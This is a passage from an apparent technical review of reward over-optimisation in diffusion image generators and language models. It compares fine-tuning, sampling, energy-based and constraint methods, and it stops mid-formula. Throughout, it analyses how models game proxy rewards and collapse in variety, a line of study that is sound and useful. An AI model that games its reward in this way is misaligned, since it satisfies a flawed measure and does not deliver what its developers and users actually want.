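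Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, tried averaging over time instead. Their classifier, trained on clean photographs of faces to recognise women, was reduced to guessing by less than a quarter of the full noise schedule. Applying it to the estimated clean image restored most of its accuracy, but its gradients still changed too abruptly from one step to the next. So they replaced each gradient g with a running average:

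v_new = 0.99 v_old + 0.01 g

The average starts at zero, so the unreliable gradients from the noisiest steps have little effect.

On small face images, this gave a slightly better match to real photographs of women than guidance from a noise-trained classifier. On a synthetic set of sports balls, the share of images that the classifier labelled as baseballs rose from 30% to 91%. FID measured against real examples of baseballs fell from 155 to 19, which is stronger evidence because the guiding classifier didn't compute it.

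The result on larger face images is less convincing. The classifier classified more than 99% of the generated faces as female, but Vaeth and colleagues observed that male faces had changed only slightly, towards features the classifier associated with female faces. Averaging removes errors that vary from step to step, but not consistent errors in how the classifier identifies female faces.

The generator offsets some of these errors by pulling each half-finished image back towards plausible ones as the classifier pushes it away. ResNet-50's gradients produced nothing recognisable by themselves, yet similar networks can steer a diffusion model to usable images. But the generator is also a learned network, and its predictions are reliable only for images like those in its training data. When Vaeth and colleagues applied their clean-image classifier directly to noisy images, the guidance pushed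 the images too far off course for the generator to correct, and the process produced no usable samples. Describing the classifier's output as an energy did not make its gradients reliable where it had no training data. Planning agents can also exploit this weakness in learned models of the world.

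## Steering image generation with a learned score of human preference

A classifier can steer a generator towards pictures of crocodiles, but it doesn't measure whether people would like the pictures. Developers therefore also train networks to predict how much people will like a picture, and use the scores to steer image generators. Some researchers fine-tune the generator to maximise such a score. Others leave the generator unchanged and sample from the tilted distribution. Both groups often use the same generator and score, so their results allow a fairly direct comparison of maximising with sampling.

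### Aesthetic and preference scores

The LAION aesthetic predictor estimates how attractive an image is from the image alone. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward also take the prompt into account and predict which image people would prefer for it. PickScore learned from people's choices between pairs of images. As Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeRaDiff*, if images A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the predicted probability that someone prefers A is

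1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

HPSv2 learned from about 790,000 such choices. CLIP's text-matching scores involve no training on preferences.

All of these scores are proxies for human preference. The aesthetic score ignores the prompt, so a beautiful landscape can score well even when the user requested a crocodile.

### Fine-tuning that maximises the score

DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, treats each denoising step as an action and gives the reward when the image is finished. It needs only the value of the score. DRaFT and AlignProp also use the score's gradient, which they propagate back through the generation steps to the network's weights. This method, called direct backpropagation, needs fewer samples but relies on the kind of gradient that caused problems in classifier guidance.

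Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several methods in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, using the open text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 40 prompts naming animals. DRaFT raised the average aesthetic score from 5.40 to 7.22, but ImageReward, which the training did not use, fell from 0.90 to 0.19. LPIPS, a measure of the visual distance between images, fell from 0.65 to 0.46, so the images became more alike. DDPO raised the aesthetic score to 6.83, with similar problems. Both results come from the last model saved before severe over-optimisation, so the results of longer training would have looked worse.

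*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls the loss of recognisable content "semantic collapse" and the loss of variety "diversity collapse". Only semantic collapse is clearly specification gaming, because maximising even a perfect measure of human preference can reduce variety.

Adding a KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent either problem. Kim, Kim and Park (2025) report in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* that AlignProp still over-optimised with a penalty, and that late in training it often produced unrecognisable images. They attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning with a penalty minimises KL(q‖T), where q is the trained model and T the tilted distribution. If T consists of two equally likely clusters of images and q covers only one of them,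 this divergence is only log 2, about 0.69 nats. Training can converge to this q, even though covering both clusters would be better.

The exact optimum is still T, so the objective doesn't by itself require collapse, but the starting point of training also matters. In a small two-dimensional test, Kim and colleagues trained a network with direct access to the target's gradient. It found every cluster when trained from scratch, but missed some when training started from a pretrained model.

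### Diffusion Alignment as Sampling

Kim and colleagues' method, Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), does not change the generator's weights. It samples approximately from the tilted distribution, with the original generator p as the reference. To do this, it uses sequential Monte Carlo, which denoises several partial images, called particles, in parallel. Most of the experiments used 16 particles and 100 denoising steps.

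At each denoising step t, DAS estimates the clean image that a particle would become and scores that estimate. Call the result r̂(x_t). DAS then uses its gradient to guide the next denoising step, drawing the new particle from

m = N( μ + σ_t² (λ_{t−1}/β) ∇r̂(x_t), σ_t² )

where μ and σ_t² are the original generator's mean and variance. The factor λ, explained below, rises from 0 to 1 during generation. Guidance is necessary because a handful of unguided particles would rarely wander into high-scoring regions.

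Guidance alone would give the wrong distribution, however, so DAS assigns each new particle a weight:

w = [ p(x_{t−1}|x_t) / m(x_{t−1}|x_t) ] × exp( [ λ_{t−1} r̂(x_{t−1}) − λ_t r̂(x_t) ] / β )

The first factor lowers a particle's weight when guidance made its move more likely than it would have been under the original generator. The second raises the weight when the particle's estimated score has improved. DAS then resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones. Without resampling, much of the computation would go to images that contribute almost nothing to the result.

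Suppose the gradient predicts that moving a particle by one standard deviation of the noise will raise r̂/β by 1, and that λ is already 1. Guidance then shifts the mean by one standard deviation. A particle that makes this move gets a first factor of e^−0.5, or 0.61. If its score rises as predicted, its weight is 0.61 × e, or 1.65. If the score doesn't rise, its weight is 0.61. DAS can therefore remove particles that followed a misleading gradient, which plain guidance can't do. It doesn't protect against adversarial patterns that do raise the score.

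When a particle's weights are multiplied over all the steps, the intermediate scores cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves exp(r(x₀)/β) for the finished image x₀, times the correction for guidance. With enough particles, the finished images therefore follow the tilted distribution even if the intermediate estimates were poor. Poor estimates only make the sampler less efficient, much as they do in VGB, the backtracking method for language models.

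The factor λ makes the score take effect gradually, which Kim and colleagues call tempering. They do this because the early estimates of the clean image are especially poor. When an image is mostly noise, the estimate is a blurred average of many possible pictures, and its score is close to meaningless. Resampling on that score would discard promising particles almost at random. After k steps, λ is 1.008^k − 1, up to a maximum of 1. It is 0.08 after 10 steps and 0.49 after 50, and it reaches 1 after nearly 90.

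Tempering was essential. Without it, the sampler over-optimised the aesthetic score and had low ImageReward even with 32 particles. With it, 4 or 8 were enough to do well on both measures. The two versions have the same target, so the target can't explain the difference.

### What DAS achieved

When Kim and colleagues used PickScore as the reward, the scores they had not optimised also improved. In the table below, SDXL is a larger generator, and Diffusion-DPO fine-tunes it on pairs of images that people have compared.

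| Generator | PickScore (optimised by DAS) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.220 | 0.284 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DAS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| SDXL | 0.225 | 0.285 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | 0.23 | 0.29 | 1.24 | 0.61 |
| SDXL with DAS | 0.255 | 0.306 | 1.40 | 0.61 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS reached target scores similar to or better than those of the fine-tuning methods DDPO and AlignProp, with better held-out scores and more variety. Three plain guidance methods, unlike fine-tuning, preserved variety and held-out scores but barely raised the target score. Kim and colleagues attribute this small gain to errors in estimating the clean image.

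DAS also beat best-of-n with equal compute, on both PickScore and the held-out HPSv2. Best-of-n gained little after a certain point because it applies the score only to finished images. The comparison shows that DAS searches more efficiently, but it doesn't show that picking the highest-scoring image led to more gaming of the score.

Another test compared DAS with SEIKO, which fine-tunes by backpropagation with a KL penalty. Each method could query the aesthetic score only 1,024 times and had to train its own approximation from the results. The better version of SEIKO scored 6.88 on the real aesthetic predictor and the corresponding version of DAS scored 6.77, but ImageReward was −0.31 for SEIKO and 1.25 for DAS. LPIPS diversity was 0.51 for SEIKO and 0.66 for DAS. The aesthetic scores are so close that weaker optimisation by DAS probably does not explain the large gap in ImageReward.

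### Held-out scores as evidence

Surveying people about every set of images is expensive, so researchers use held-out scores, which played no part in the optimisation, as stand-ins for the true objective. A method can exploit errors unique to a held-out score only by chance. If the held-out score falls while the target score rises, something has probably gone wrong.

A rising held-out score is much weaker evidence of success, because two scores can share errors. PickScore and HPSv2 both build on CLIP and were trained on people's choices between generated images. If the people in both datasets tended to prefer saturated colours at first glance, both scores would reward excessive saturation.

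The Gaussian example from language-model fine-tuning can show how much shared error matters. Suppose the target score is v + a + b and the held-out score is v + a + c, where v is the true value, a is an error that both scores share, and b and c are separate errors. If all four are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, tilting by the target score at β = 1 raises the means of v, a and b by 1 each. The average target score therefore rises by 3 and the average held-out score by 2, but half of the held-out gain is shared error, since true value rises by only 1.

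The stand-in scores are more informative when they measure something the target omits. For example, ImageReward can detect when images optimised for the aesthetic score no longer show the requested animal, because it measures the match with the prompt, which the aesthetic score doesn't. HPSv2 is a weaker check when PickScore is the target, because the two measure nearly the same thing. Kim and colleagues illustrate human appeal with example images, which help but can't replace a blind survey.

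Lee and colleagues checked their results more carefully in a different field, the design of DNA sequences that increase gene activity. They trained two networks on separate parts of a dataset of about 700,000 laboratory measurements, and used one as the reward and the other as the evaluator. This removes errors that come from particular training examples, but the networks had the same design and could still share errors on unusual sequences. As a further check, they used a third network, trained independently to predict whether the DNA would be accessible in a cell. Their method balanced predicted activity, performance on these checks, and variety better than the fine-tuning methods they compared it with, but nobody tested the new sequences in cells.

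### Training the sampler's results back into the generator

DAS is slow because it repeats its search for every image. Lee and colleagues' method, DAV, uses a similar search to produce training data. In each round, the current generator first produces several candidates for each denoising step, and the program chooses among them using the estimated reward. Ordinary training then makes the generator more likely to produce the resulting image sequences.

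This training minimises KL(T‖q) instead of KL(q‖T), where T is now the target for that round. The reversed divergence averages over images from the target, so it is infinite if the generator gives no probability to one of the target's clusters. This pushes the generator to keep every kind of image the search found.

The results below are averages over three runs, with the aesthetic score as the reward.

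| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAV, also searching at run time | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| DAV with a KL penalty, also searching at run time | 8.66 | 1.14 | 0.58 |

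DRaFT and DAS have the same aesthetic score, which allows a direct comparison of maximising and sampling. DAS did much better on both other measures, diversity and ImageReward. The diversity result is more reliable because DRaFT's ImageReward varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.64.

DAV achieved a higher aesthetic score than DRaFT and kept ImageReward slightly above the original generator's, but it lost some variety. Its anchor to the original generator also weakens during training, because each round starts from the latest generator. Repeated rounds therefore have much the same effect as lowering the temperature, as in the language-model experiments that reset the reference. The version with a KL penalty limits this drift by penalising distance from the original generator, which explains its lower score and greater variety.

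### Reducing over-optimisation while training on a reward

Kang and colleagues kept the reward gradient and the usual KL(q‖p) penalty, but changed how training uses them. Their method, SQDF, takes a partly denoised image from a store of earlier examples and denoises it by one step. A second network, called a consistency model, then predicts the finished image directly. Training adjusts the generator to reduce

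−γ^(t−1) r(predicted image) + β KL(new step‖original step)

where γ is between 0 and 1. The score of the predicted image stands in for the "soft Q-function", which measures how much reward a partial image can be expected to lead to, allowing for later KL penalties. Because SQDF works on one step at a time, it doesn't have to backpropagate through the whole generation process.

Kang and colleagues also ran a test with limited access to the aesthetic score. SEIKO's higher-scoring version reached 7.80 and the corresponding version of SQDF reached 7.87, a difference within the variation between runs. ImageReward was −1.69 for SEIKO and 1.14 for SQDF, and LPIPS diversity was 0.36 and 0.49 respectively. Both methods train on reward gradients with a KL penalty, and neither samples from the tilted distribution as DAS does.

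They made further comparisons at equal reward by tracking the other scores throughout training. With HPSv2 as the target, SQDF had the best prompt alignment and diversity at each reward level. They also varied the strength of the KL penalty for SQDF, DDPO and DRaFT, and SQDF had the best trade-off at most settings. Its advantage is therefore unlikely to be due simply to a better-chosen penalty.

Tests of SQDF's separate parts are harder to interpret, because each change could just reflect the usual trade-off between aesthetic score and variety. Removing the store of earlier examples raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 and slightly reduced variety. Removing the consistency model lowered the score to 7.10 and increased variety.

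The factor γ had a larger effect. Setting it to 1 eventually gave a higher aesthetic score but much worse alignment and variety. A smaller γ reduces the reward's influence on early denoising steps while leaving the KL penalty at full strength. With γ = 0.9, the effective temperature 50 steps before the end is about 175 times higher than at the last step. Tempering in DAS similarly weakens the score in early steps, when estimates of the finished image are least reliable. Removing this protection from either method made over-optimisation worse, although DAS works by sampling and the other method by training.

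### How much of the gain comes from sampling

The comparisons at equal scores rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that DAS looks better only because it optimises less. They don't show whether its advantage comes from sampling or from the influence of the original generator, because DAS uses that generator at every step, while DRaFT changes the generator's weights with no penalty for moving away from the original. SQDF shows that sampling from the tilted distribution isn't necessary to avoid the worst over-optimisation, and AlignProp shows that a KL penalty isn't always enough. Most plausibly, methods do well when they keep each step close to what the original generator would do, particularly while the score is unreliable. A better test would match the methods on their distance from the original generator as well as on the score.

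DAS also may not come close to sampling from its stated target. Kim and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 for PickScore. DAS raised the average PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.036, and the tilted distribution multiplies an image's weight by e³⁶⁰ for a gain of that size. An image that scored another 0.001 higher would get 22,000 times more weight again. The original generator might make such images rare enough to compensate, but nobody can check this by drawing ordinary samples. An exact sampler at this β could well produce stranger images than DAS does.

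*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) notes that the guarantee for sequential Monte Carlo holds only in the limit of infinitely many particles. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows how badly a small population of particles can do. If only one starting pattern of noise in 10,000 leads towards the high-reward images, a population of 16 has about a 0.16% chance of including one. Guidance can help later, but the number of particles needed may grow exponentially with the distance between the starting distribution and the target. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out a related difficulty in that most partial outputs give little indication of whether they will earn a high reward.

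In a toy example with one large cluster and eight small ones, DAS wasted particles in poor regions and had difficulty finding the best one. Oh and colleagues address this by running several MCMC chains at different temperatures to improve the starting noise. The hot chains move freely between regions, the coldest one samples at the intended temperature, and occasional swaps pass good starting points from hot to cold. This improved results on prompts that specify where objects should go or how many there should be. The improvement also means that earlier samplers missed high-reward images with high probability under their target distributions.

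Resampling can also fill the population with copies of a few particles. In *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), a different group from the creators of DAS, avoid this by steering every particle towards the one with the highest estimated score. They prove that their guidance is the limit of sample-based guidance towards a tilted distribution as the temperature approaches zero. Their method therefore leans towards maximising the score, yet it came first in 29 of 36 comparisons with sequential Monte Carlo and ordinary best-of-n. Its example images also had more varied layouts than those from sequential Monte Carlo. Good scores don't rule out gaming, but these results make it harder to attribute the images' variety to random sampling.

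### Choosing the strength of the penalty after training

If staying close to the original generator matters this much, developers need a way to choose how close. Training a separate model for each value of β takes a lot of computing time. Manujith and colleagues needed about 336 GPU hours for one version of SDXL. Their method, DeRaDiff, trains one version and adjusts how strongly it is held to the original while generating images.

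The idea follows from the formula for the tilted distribution. Let T_β be the target at temperature β, and combine it with the original generator p using a weight λ:

p^(1−λ) × T_β^λ ∝ p^(1−λ) × p^λ exp(λr/β) = p exp(λr/β)

The result is the target at temperature β/λ. With λ = 0 it is the original generator, and with λ = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. For diffusion models, DeRaDiff applies the same mixture at every denoising step. If both generators add the same amount of noise, this only requires averaging their means:

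μ_new = (1−λ) μ_original + λ μ_tuned

The formula is exact for finished images but approximate when applied step by step, for the same reason that adding gradients is inexact in guidance.

Manujith and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL at six strengths, from β = 500 to β = 10,000, and checked how well DeRaDiff could imitate one version using another. Starting from β = 2,000, its average PickScore was within 0.14% of the fine-tuned model's score at every higher β. That small error is not very impressive, because the fine-tuned models' scores at those strengths differ by only about 0.2%. Imitating β = 500 from the same starting point gave an error of 1.3%. This requires λ = 4, which exaggerates the difference between the two generators instead of averaging them, and λ values above 1 can produce artefacts like those of over-optimisation.

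A more useful test went in the other direction, starting with the version trained at β = 500, which was over-optimised and had the lowest PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP scores of the six. Mixing it with the original generator at λ = 0.25 to imitate β = 2,000 recovered much of the detail and style of images from the version trained at β = 2,000. So the damage from over-optimisation can be at least partly reversible if developers keep the original generator.

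DeRaDiff lets a developer try many strengths with little compute, but it doesn't identify the best one. Each of the three average scores varies by less than 1% between β = 1,000 and β = 10,000, so the developer has little basis for choosing a strength without asking people to compare the images.

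## Training methods that replace or reshape the reward with an energy

Three methods for training language models have "energy" in their names but use an energy for different purposes. Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT) trains the language model to produce outputs that resemble example answers, without a reward model. Energy Rank Alignment (ERA) keeps an explicit reward but aims for a range of good outputs instead of the single best one. An Energy-Based Reward Model (EBRM) adjusts the scores from a reward model, and ordinary reinforcement learning then maximises the adjusted scores.

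### Matching the features of example answers

Developers can train a model to write code by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by running tests. Where no such check exists, they usually use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each token of an example answer from the tokens before it. During this training the model always continues from the example's text, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

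Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, propose EBFT as a way to train on the model's own outputs without a check. It minimises

L = average over prompts of ‖F_model − F_examples‖²

F_model is the average feature vector of the model's answers to a prompt, and F_examples is the same average for the example answers. Each feature vector is a list of several thousand numbers, which are the internal activations at three depths of a frozen copy of the model, made before fine-tuning, when it processes the text.

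A dataset usually has only one example answer per prompt, so the program uses that answer's features in place of F_examples. On average this adds only a constant to the loss. The model then writes four short continuations of the prompt, each eight tokens long for code, and each continuation ŷ earns

r(ŷ) = 2 φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ)·(average φ of the other continuations)

where φ gives the features and y is the example answer. The method therefore still uses a reward, but computes it from examples instead of learning it from human judgements. The first term rewards similarity to the example, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other continuations.

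The second term prevents the model from collapsing onto a single answer. Suppose that 60% of the example answers to a prompt are A and 40% are B, and that their feature vectors have length one and are at right angles. If the model gives A with probability a, the average reward for A is 1.2 − 2a. The rewards for A and B are equal at a = 0.6, and B gets the higher reward if the model gives A more often than that. Without the second term, A would always get 1.2 and B 0.8, so the model would learn to give only A.

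The link to energies comes from a variant with a KL penalty. Its optimum is the original model's distribution p tilted by an energy:

q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(−χ·φ(y))

The energy χ·φ(y) is a weighted sum of the features, with a separate set of weights χ for each prompt. The best weights make the example answers most probable, subject to a limit on the size of the weights. The energy is only a way to interpret the method, because EBFT never computes χ and Jelassi and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their experiments.

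### Accuracy and perplexity

In the main coding test, Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 programming questions with example solutions. The table shows averages over three sets of test problems. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out example solutions, so lower is better.

| Training | Solved in one try | Solved within 16 tries | Perplexity |
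|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 1.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 1.34 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 1.23 |
| RLVR | 53.5% | 75.2% | 2.17 |
| RLVR after some supervised fine-tuning | 52.4% | 74.9% | 1.48 |

EBFT matched RLVR's accuracy without running any tests on the code during training. It also predicted the example solutions better than supervised fine-tuning did, even though supervised fine-tuning optimises for that directly.

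The perplexity comparison with RLVR is less fair, since the RLVR runs had no KL penalty and adding one might have limited the damage. High perplexity also isn't evidence of gaming, because a model that always writes the same correct solution will be bad at predicting other people's solutions.

EBFT also works on text that nobody can check automatically. After training with EBFT on 40,000 samples of plain Python code without instructions, the model solved 54.8% of problems in one try, compared with 50.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The main drawback is training time. One pass through the question-and-answer data took about 36 hours, while RLVR took 28 hours and supervised fine-tuning took half an hour.

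The translation test offers a limited check for reward gaming, because Jelassi and colleagues also measured COMET, a learned score of translation quality that RLVR did not optimise. RLVR's reward was BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with an example translation. Both methods started from the same Llama3.2-1B model after some supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | BLEU | COMET | Best COMET of 16 tries |
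|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.158 | 0.711 | 0.793 |
| RLVR | 0.195 | 0.724 | 0.781 |
| EBFT | 0.185 | 0.734 | 0.800 |

RLVR did better on the score it optimised and worse on COMET. Its COMET score for single translations still rose, so this isn't the usual pattern of over-optimisation. The fall in its best-of-16 score suggests that its translations became less varied.

### What could go wrong with feature matching

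Unlike a reward model, EBFT's loss gives some protection against exploits. A reward model can score an exploit higher than any good answer, but no set of outputs can have a lower feature-matching loss than the example answers, so an exploit can at best tie with them.

Many distributions can tie for the lowest loss, however, because a few thousand averages can't determine the probability of each of the roughly 4 × 10³⁷ eight-token continuations that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows. Jelassi and colleagues note that with rich enough features, only the true distribution of example answers would minimise the loss, and they suggest that theirs come close to this. If a piece of nonsense has the same features as a good answer, the loss is the same whichever one the model writes. The model would have to produce such nonsense by chance before training could reinforce it, because EBFT learns only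 from sampled text and doesn't follow the feature network's gradient.

The guarantee also applies only to the exact loss. In practice, Jelassi and colleagues rescale the features so that a few strongly correlated ones don't dominate, and they strengthen the similarity term. They acknowledge that this procedure doesn't minimise any particular loss. When they halved or removed the diversity term without also using supervised fine-tuning, the model's predictions of the example answers got worse during training and its task performance was somewhat worse.

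Flaws in the example answers are a separate problem. If 10% of the example solutions contain a certain bug, a model that minimises the loss perfectly will write the bug 10% of the time. The model is doing what the objective specifies, not gaming it, but the designers still don't want the bug. RLVR would penalise the bug if the tests caught it.

Jelassi and colleagues did not search for nonsense with matching features or corrupt the examples, so their evidence on these two problems is indirect. The gains on test problems and COMET make severe gaming unlikely in these runs, because neither measure depends on the feature network. On plain Python code, accuracy levelled off while the feature-matching loss kept falling. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to differences between the training data and the test problems, but it could also be an early stage of over-optimisation. A much longer run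 would help to distinguish the two.

The choice of feature network mattered surprisingly little. A network with random weights did only modestly worse than the trained one, and a network with 7 billion parameters did about as well as one with 1.5 billion, so the example answers may account for most of the benefit. In reward-model experiments, by contrast, larger proxy models were clearly harder to over-optimise.

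### Aiming for a spread of good outputs

Chennakesavalu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Energy Rank Alignment*, designed their method mainly for chemistry, where a program can often compute the property that a chemist wants. A chemist usually needs many different candidate molecules, since most will fail later for other reasons. ERA therefore aims for this distribution:

q(x) ∝ p(x)^(γ/(1+γ)) × exp( −E(x) / (β(1+γ)) )

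Here E is the energy, p is the original model and β is the temperature, though Chennakesavalu and colleagues use β for the inverse temperature. The parameter γ sets the influence of the original model. As γ grows, the target approaches p, and at γ = 0 it becomes the Boltzmann distribution, which doesn't depend on p. The usual KL-penalised target always includes p at full strength, so a designer can weaken its influence only by lowering the temperature, which also makes the outputs less varied. In ERA, a designer can use γ to change the influence of p without changing the temperature.

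Weakening the influence of the original model also weakens protection against exploits. In the three-answer example from the start, sampling from the usual target at β = 2 produces the exploit 2% of the time. Under ERA, this rises to 9% at γ = 1 and 90% at γ = 0.

Training uses pairs of outputs from the original model. For each pair, the target sets the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities, in which the normalising sum Z cancels. At β = 1 and γ = 0, for example, a molecule with an energy one unit lower than another's should be 2.7 times as likely. ERA adjusts the model until its ratios match the target's. DPO also learns from pairs, but uses only which output is better. If each pair appears once, DPO's loss can keep falling as the probability of the worse output goes to zero.

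### Results in chemistry and language

The chemistry model was small, with 3.5 million parameters, and wrote molecules as strings of characters. Chennakesavalu and colleagues trained it towards chosen values of four properties, including the number of rings and a standard estimate of drug-likeness. The distributions of these properties moved as intended and the molecules remained varied, even with γ = 0. But the share of strings that described a chemically possible molecule fell from 88% to between 54% and 84%.

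It's surprising that so many were valid, given the stated target. In the drug-likeness test, an invalid string had an energy of 4.5, compared with 0 for a perfect molecule. At the test's lowest temperature, 0.05, this makes each invalid string about 10³⁹ times less likely than a perfect molecule. But the vocabulary of 324 tokens allows about 10¹²⁵⁵ strings of 500 tokens, the longest in the training data, and nearly all of them are invalid, so an exact sampler would almost certainly return an invalid string. The trained model didn't, presumably because it started from the original model's weights and learned only from that model's outputs, which kept it close to the original even though the formula has no term for this.

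This implicit anchor wasn't always enough. In another test, the model had to improve a property of a given molecule while keeping the result similar to the original. With γ = 0, fewer than 25% of the outputs were valid. Setting γ to 0.1 raised this to 81% when the property was drug-likeness and 91% when it was solubility in oil relative to water.

Chennakesavalu and colleagues also compared ERA with DPO on drug-likeness. About 20% of the DPO model's molecules were valid at the first checkpoint and none were at later ones. The DPO loss was still falling, so the objective was improving while the outputs became useless. ERA's share of valid molecules began at about 85% and declined slowly. The researchers caution that they did not tune DPO extensively.

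A later revision of the paper added a harder task, finding molecules that a program predicts will bind to either of two enzymes. ERA scored 0.985 and 0.989 on a measure of how quickly a method finds its ten best molecules, while the better of two established methods scored 0.865 and 0.783. The measure counts only molecules scored after training, not the 40,000 scored to build the training set. The same program supplied the energy and scored the results, so the test couldn't detect molecules that scored well only because of the program's errors. Chennakesavalu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train the model to favour molecules that chemists can easily make.

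The language experiments used GPT-2 and LLaMA 2, which are far weaker than current models. With GPT-2, the energy came from a classifier that detects positive film reviews. Text became less coherent when the original model had less influence, similar to how the chemistry model produced invalid strings.

Chennakesavalu and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, using a smaller, already fine-tuned chat model to supply the energy. An answer had low energy if the smaller model was likely to write it. A separate safety classifier rated 5.4% of the original answers unsafe, and the strongest settings reduced that share by over 90%. Because the classifier was independent, this is better evidence than the enzyme result. But it measures only safety, so a model that refused every request could also score well.

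### An energy over possible scores

*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) defines an energy over an answer and a possible score for it. The energy is low when the score is plausible for that answer, so low energy doesn't mean that the answer is good. For example, a terrible answer paired with a very low score has low energy.

The method adds a small network f to an existing reward model. From e, the reward model's internal representation of an answer, it defines a distribution over scores r:

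P(r | e) = exp(f(e, r)) / Z(e)

Human comparisons don't include numerical scores, so Lochab and Zhang use the existing reward model's scores as training data. They discard the comparisons where the reward model disagrees with the human choice, about 25% of the total. They then add noise to each remaining score and train f to distinguish the noisy score from 768 random alternatives. The noise is meant to keep f from treating any one score as exactly right.

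To score a new answer, the program starts from the reward model's score if it is between −2 and 2, and otherwise from a random number in that range. It then takes up to 50 small steps towards the most plausible score and returns the result. Scoring takes about twice as long as with the reward model alone, but less time than with an ensemble of three.

Lochab and Zhang present the method as a way to represent uncertainty, and the learned distributions vary sensibly, being wider for open-ended chat than for reasoning or safety questions. But reinforcement learning receives only the most plausible score, so it does not penalise an answer for having a very uncertain score. The network also learns from the original reward model's scores, so it may repeat that model's consistent mistakes. Some of the benefit might come from the random restart for extreme scores, in which case capping the reward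 would achieve part of it.

The reward model in the main experiments had 44 million parameters. On one benchmark, the energy helped it score the more harmless answer higher in 58.1% of pairs, up from 52.1%, and the more helpful answer higher in 53.0%, up from 48.6%. On a second benchmark, average accuracy rose from 55.1% to 56.2%. Accuracy on that benchmark's safety questions rose from 40.9% to 42.4%, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81.0% to 78.2%. These are weak reward models, since random guessing would get about 50% of pairs right, and their accuracy on the safety questions was below that even with the energy.

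Lochab and Zhang measured over-optimisation. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps at several strengths of KL penalty, and scored its answers with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. With the energy, the gold score peaked higher and began to fall later than with the original reward model or any of three ways of combining an ensemble. It still fell eventually, as it did with every other method. The methods differed less when the KL penalty was strong.

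Slowing training would have delayed the fall without raising the peak. Since the peak did rise, the adjusted scores were probably more accurate on the answers that the language model learned to write. The gold model also supplied the preference labels for training the reward model, as in the original over-optimisation experiments, so the result shows better agreement with the gold model, but not necessarily with people.

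### What the designers still have to specify

Each method depends on its designers getting something right. Only Lochab and Zhang set out to measure over-optimisation, by checking the language model's answers against a gold reward model throughout training. The EBFT experiments also tracked training loss and test accuracy, but to measure performance, not to test for gaming.

| Method | What the designers supply | What the training aims for | What the experiments measured |
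|---|---|---|---|
| EBFT | Example answers and a feature network | The same average features as the examples | Task performance, perplexity and feature-matching loss |
| ERA | An energy for every output, a temperature and the original model's influence | A spread of low-energy outputs | Target properties, variety, valid molecules and safety |
| EBRM | Human comparisons, a reward model and a KL penalty | The highest adjusted reward, less the penalty | Benchmark accuracy and over-optimisation against a gold model |

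## Stating requirements as constraints to satisfy

A chatbot trained with a reward for brevity may learn to give answers too short to be useful. A limit of 200 words doesn't have this effect, because a 50-word answer gets no more credit than a 150-word one. The main attraction of constraints is that once an output meets the requirement, scoring better on the measure gains nothing, so training is less strongly driven towards the outputs that the measure overrates most.

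The main objection is that an output can meet a constraint to the letter and still be bad. A 150-word answer, for example, can be false, rude or off the subject. The choice among outputs that pass then depends on something else, such as the original model's tendencies, a second score or the order in which a search finds them. A demanding threshold on a flawed measure also selects for the flaws, as the threshold of 9 did in the three-answer example and as Kwa and colleagues proved for heavy-tailed errors.

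Designers usually combine constraints with an objective to maximise, and maximising it uses up any slack the constraints leave. For example, a system that maximises helpfulness under a limit on harm will cause as much harm as the limit allows if more harmful answers score as more helpful.

### How a Lagrange multiplier turns a constraint into a reward

Training programs usually enforce a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, which is an adjustable weight on the constrained score. Suppose the designers want a model q to stay as close as possible to the original model p while its average reward reaches at least θ. The program works with

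L(q, μ) = −KL(q‖p) + μ ( Σ q(x) r(x) − θ )

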